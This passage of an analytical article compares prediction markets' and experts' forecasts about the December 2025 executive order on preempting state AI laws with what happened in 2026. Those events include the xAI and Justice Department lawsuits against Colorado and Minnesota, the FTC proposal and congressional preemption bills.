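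An executive order does not count either, so the December order does not resolve the market YES. Withholding of BEAD money by Commerce from states with AI laws would not count, but the same condition would if Congress passed it as a statute. A bill based on section 8 would count despite its exceptions. On 24 November 2025, the price on Manifold was 38% and traders had exchanged only Ṁ725. By 24 March 2026, the date of the latest recorded price, the total had reached about Ṁ2,300 and the price was 24%.

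In the other market, the user AdamK asks whether a federal moratorium on "most forms of state level AI regulation" will be in place at any point before 2030. To count, the moratorium must cover state rules on liability and on reducing catastrophic risk. A restriction also counts if it applies only as a condition for "more than $10B in federal funding" to most states, and AdamK would look for a credible estimate of the sum if necessary.

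AdamK ruled that the question could also resolve YES in other ways. One is if a court decides that state AI regulation is broadly unconstitutional and the decision is upheld. Another is if the executive branch systematically deprives states that regulate AI of more than $10 billion, "on average (across states)", over at most ten years or the length of the moratorium, whichever is shorter. Before resolving YES on executive action, AdamK would wait for court challenges to conclude and for a clear accounting of what a state would lose by legislating.

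If "on average" means $10 billion for each state, the BEAD condition falls far short, because $20 billion divided among fifty states is $400 million each. But AdamK also believed that the final Senate version of the 2025 moratorium would have qualified, and that version put at most about $850 million per state at stake. That belief is consistent with the $10 billion threshold only if the threshold is a national total.

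On that reading, the BEAD money is large enough in principle, but Commerce would have to withhold more than half of it. The original rule also requires the condition to affect a majority of states, and a policy against "onerous" laws might not. Such a policy might also allow many kinds of regulation, in which case it would not be a moratorium on "most forms" of it.

The courts could also take years. Morrison Foerster explains that funding conditions must relate to the program's purpose and must not be coercive. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but in 2012 it rejected a threat to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money. Courts have generally applied the same limits to conditions the executive branch adds, and the executive branch must also follow the criteria Congress wrote for the program.

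The only recorded price for AdamK's market is 34%, on 16 December 2025, five days after the signing. Just five traders had taken part, exchanging Ṁ550, according to Manifold. Without an earlier price, it is unclear whether the order raised it. The 34% is also not an estimate for the executive route alone, because Congress could still pass a moratorium before 2030.

The third market, Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028*, has the narrowest criteria. It requires a federal statute that preempts major provisions of SB 53 and explicitly excludes executive orders, agency rules, court decisions and funding conditions without express preemption. The table applies the three sets of criteria to the order and to some of its possible consequences, assuming each happens before the market's deadline.

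| Event | Neyman: federal preemption law | AdamK: moratorium | SB 53 market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump signs the December order | No | No | No |
| Commerce withholds over $10 billion of BEAD money from a majority of states, and the courts allow it | No | Possibly, if it deters most forms of AI regulation | No |
| The FCC adopts a disclosure standard that displaces SB 53 | No | No, too narrow | No |
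| The Supreme Court finds state AI regulation broadly unconstitutional | No | Possibly | No |
| Congress expressly preempts SB 53 and similar laws, but no others | Yes | No, too narrow | Yes |
| Congress denies a majority of states over $10 billion if they regulate AI, without express preemption | Yes | Yes, if it covers most forms of AI regulation | No |

Neyman's and AdamK's prices are therefore estimates of the likelihood of different events. A narrow law passed in 2026 would satisfy only Neyman's criteria, and a broad moratorium passed in 2028 would satisfy only AdamK's, so a trader could reasonably have thought either event more likely.

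## Forecasts about the order's effects, and what happened in 2026

Two months before Trump signed the order, Benaich (2025) predicted in *State of AI Report 2025* that Trump would issue an executive order "to ban state AI legislation" and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, publishes the report every year with about ten predictions, which he grades a year later.

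### A prediction that needed the Supreme Court

The prediction behind Manifold's *SOAI#10* market included the Supreme Court from the start, although the market's title doesn't mention it. The Court was already in the version given in the blog post *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (12 October 2025), so the market's creator must have shortened the wording.

The missing words made a big difference, because the prediction, read literally, had almost no chance of coming true. Manifold showed a price of 82% on 18 April 2026, only nine days after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. Cases rarely get from a first filing to a Supreme Court decision within six months, and State of AI was due to publish its grade in October. The price makes more sense as a bet that the grader would be lenient. One trader argued that anyone who worded the prediction as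 Benaich's firm had would probably see the order as fulfilling it.

In mid-2026, State of AI called the prediction "partially resolved", because Trump had signed an order and the AI Litigation Task Force had existed since January. It said it would count the prediction as a hit only if the Supreme Court ruled against the order or its key applications. Injunctions from lower courts would point to a partial hit. The prediction would be a miss if the task force's lawsuits succeeded or did not reach the Supreme Court in time.

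State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* graded the prediction "Partial" in October 2026. It explained that the order had targeted state laws through lawsuits and funding pressure, but there was no matching Supreme Court ruling. It mentions no injunction against the order from any other court, so the prediction should have been a miss by State of AI's own mid-year test. The grade fits better with its general definition of a partial, a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". State of AI Report advises readers to treat its partials "with appropriate suspicion" because it grades itself. It graded five of its ten predictions from 2025 as partials, and never more than two in any earlier year.

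A partial grade does not fit the Manifold market's rule, which provides only for YES or NO. The creator's fallback, asking an AI model, does not apply because State of AI has given a grade. The 82% price has a Brier score of 0.03 if the market resolves YES and 0.67 if it resolves NO. Manifold also lets creators settle a market at a percentage, and a settlement at 50% would give a score of 0.10.

### Would a court block California's or New York's law?

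On 26 December 2025, Good Judgment Open opened two questions about state laws. *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court…* (2025) was about SB 53. *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal…* (2025) was about the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety and transparency of the biggest AI developers, which Governor Kathy Hochul had signed that month.

The criteria were the same for both. Any of three outcomes was enough for a yes: an injunction or temporary restraining order against enforcing any part of the law, a declaratory judgment that any provision was illegal, unconstitutional or preempted, or a settlement that stopped enforcement. The relief had to take effect, but the plaintiff did not have to be the federal government.

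On 13 February 2026, the crowd gave the SB 53 question a 72.4% chance of resolving yes, up 13 points from a month earlier. The only recorded figure for the RAISE Act is 50% on the day the question opened, which probably reflects very few forecasts.

Both questions very probably resolved no. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), which reviewed the year's disputes over preemption on 29 November, mentions no ruling against either law. It lists as unresolved whether the task force would obtain a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. If so, the 72.4% forecast scores 0.52, about twice as bad as a forecast of 50%. The crowd may have focused on how little a yes required and given too little thought to whether anyone was about to sue California or New York.

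### What experts expected in December 2025

Lawyers who wrote about the order in December expected it to have less effect. Gibson Dunn predicted that its practical impact would be limited in the short and medium term, and that courts were unlikely to grant injunctions against state AI laws. The firm doubted that any federal law preempted the main laws in Colorado or California. The government could also argue that the state laws unconstitutionally interfered with interstate commerce. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, but Gibson Dunn found no evidence that the main AI laws did. Even a neutral law can be struck down if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from pork producers in 2023.

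Gibson Dunn also thought the BEAD money was too small to influence many states, especially California. It doubted the FCC could adopt a disclosure standard, because the agency regulates telecommunications and has little authority over AI companies.

Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made more specific predictions. Scott Singer thought the most likely outcome was a federal system for reporting AI incidents. SB 53 includes a mechanism for deferring to federal rules, which makes it easier for a federal standard to replace part of it. Singer expected the rest of the order to fail in court. Alasdair Phillips-Robins thought the order might discourage some Republican state legislators from pursuing AI laws. Anton Leicht thought the order could either push Congress to act or strengthen the opposition until after the midterm elections, with the second a bit more likely.

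MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* expected the Justice Department to challenge some of the more controversial laws, but did not expect the order to change the outcome. It called the order's effect on state legislation impossible to predict.

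The administration also based part of its case for the order on forecasts. Trump said that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts*. Three days before the signing, he had written that AI would be "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" under fifty sets of state rules, as LexisNexis' *Will Trump’s Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025) reported. His adviser David Sacks argued that the federal government could override the states because of its authority over interstate commerce, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026).

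A year later, the United States still had no federal standard, and the industry had grown very quickly. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. Trump's prediction was clearly wrong on that timescale. But this doesn't show that state laws cost companies nothing, particularly since Colorado's original AI Act, the only law the order names, never took effect.

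### The Justice Department in court

The company xAI brought the first case on 9 April 2026, suing to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. It argued that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Justice Department then moved to join the case against the state. This appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

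Gibson Dunn had expected the department to rely on federal preemption or interstate commerce. In its announcement, the department instead emphasized equal protection, arguing that Colorado unlawfully required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race or sex while exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity. The order allows for such arguments because it also covers state laws that are "otherwise unlawful."

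On 27 April, Judge Cyrus Chung temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the law, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). The state could not act on any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The court had not yet decided that request or whether the law was constitutional. Jenner & Block reported that xAI had agreed to submit a motion after the department intervened, so the parties may have agreed to the pause.

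A similar question about Colorado would probably have resolved yes under Good Judgment Open's criteria. The forecasters who gave SB 53 a 72% chance of being blocked had a reasonable idea of how easily a court might pause a state AI law, but neither xAI nor the department had chosen California for this case.

On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notices to consumers, which gave the administration much of what it wanted before any court had ruled on the merits. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

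It has been less successful in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification" tools, used to make fake nude images of people. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department invoked the December order in the filing, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It argued that the law was broader than federal law and would cover even an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. But it took no side on whether the court should block the law during the case, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

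On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and criticized xAI for waiting almost three months to sue, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (MLex, 2026).

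Neither Carson's prediction of a brick wall nor Singer's prediction of defeat has therefore been properly tested. Events in Minnesota supported Gibson Dunn's doubts about injunctions, but the Colorado pause is a partial exception. In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*), so its existence is not evidence of more lawsuits against states.

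### Broadband money, the FCC and the FTC

The other agencies moved more slowly, and Commerce had already missed its March deadline. In its November review, Broadband Breakfast named the order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws. It did not mention any state losing BEAD money or any FCC standard. A broadband publication would probably have mentioned a state losing broadband money over an AI law, though a short review can leave things out. If no state has lost any, Gibson Dunn's prediction that the money would not change states' decisions remains untested.

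On 1 July, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already replaced that act. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

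Gibson Dunn warned in December that an FTC policy statement, though not binding on states, might cause difficulties for companies that the FTC thought had adjusted their models to satisfy state requirements. Such a company could face pressure from both the federal and state governments while the state law remained fully in force.

### The search for a federal law

On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress did not pass it. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

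Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years. The preemption covered laws on developing AI models but not laws on deploying them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the bill's requirement for regular outside audits, but noted that the preemption clause might also remove some child safety laws without adequately replacing them. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. This is close to the outcome Leicht had considered more likely.

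The two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing it to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal standard. States could then exceed that standard, whereas Trump wanted a single rulebook.

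Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible. Singer's incident reporting system could still come through such a standard. Singer gave no deadline for the system, but the order had not produced one after almost a year.

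### Did the order deter the states?

The order had no direct legal effect, though an order can influence what states do even when it leaves their legal powers unchanged. The clearest legal result of the campaign around it was the temporary pause in Colorado. In Minnesota, the state law, rather than the order, changed a company's behavior. xAI had already changed its chatbot, Grok, in the state before the September ruling, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

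The best evidence that the order deterred states is Colorado's retreat from its original AI law. Jenner & Block noted that the state's legislators had previously been able to agree only on a delay, yet they passed a replacement within five weeks of xAI's lawsuit. The Justice Department's intervention raised the cost of defending the original law, which the order had singled out.

But Colorado was already moving in this direction before the order. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024 and later urged legislators to revise it. Bateman and colleagues noted in December 2025 that amendments were already under way. The June start date also gave legislators a reason to finish in the spring. And xAI might have sued without the executive order, since its case rested on the Constitution. The federal pressure probably helped, but it is hard to say how much of the final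 law Colorado would have passed without it.

Other states kept legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after Trump signed the order. Minnesota passed its nudification ban almost unanimously in May. According to Transformer, Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which requires audits of whether frontier AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. The order did not stop states from regulating AI, but these examples don't show how many bills there would have been without it.

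Phillips-Robins's prediction about Republican legislators is especially difficult to check. A legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no public record, and bills also fail for unrelated reasons. Labor unions, for example, helped defeat data center restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, said in June that he disagreed with Trump on preemption. His statement is one sign that the order had not imposed party discipline, although a prominent candidate may have less to fear from Washington than a state legislator does.

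Attorneys general showed little sign of backing off. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development*, 2026). On 14 October, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Those suits rely on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The order targets laws written specifically for AI, so even a state that took the order's threats seriously could have sued.
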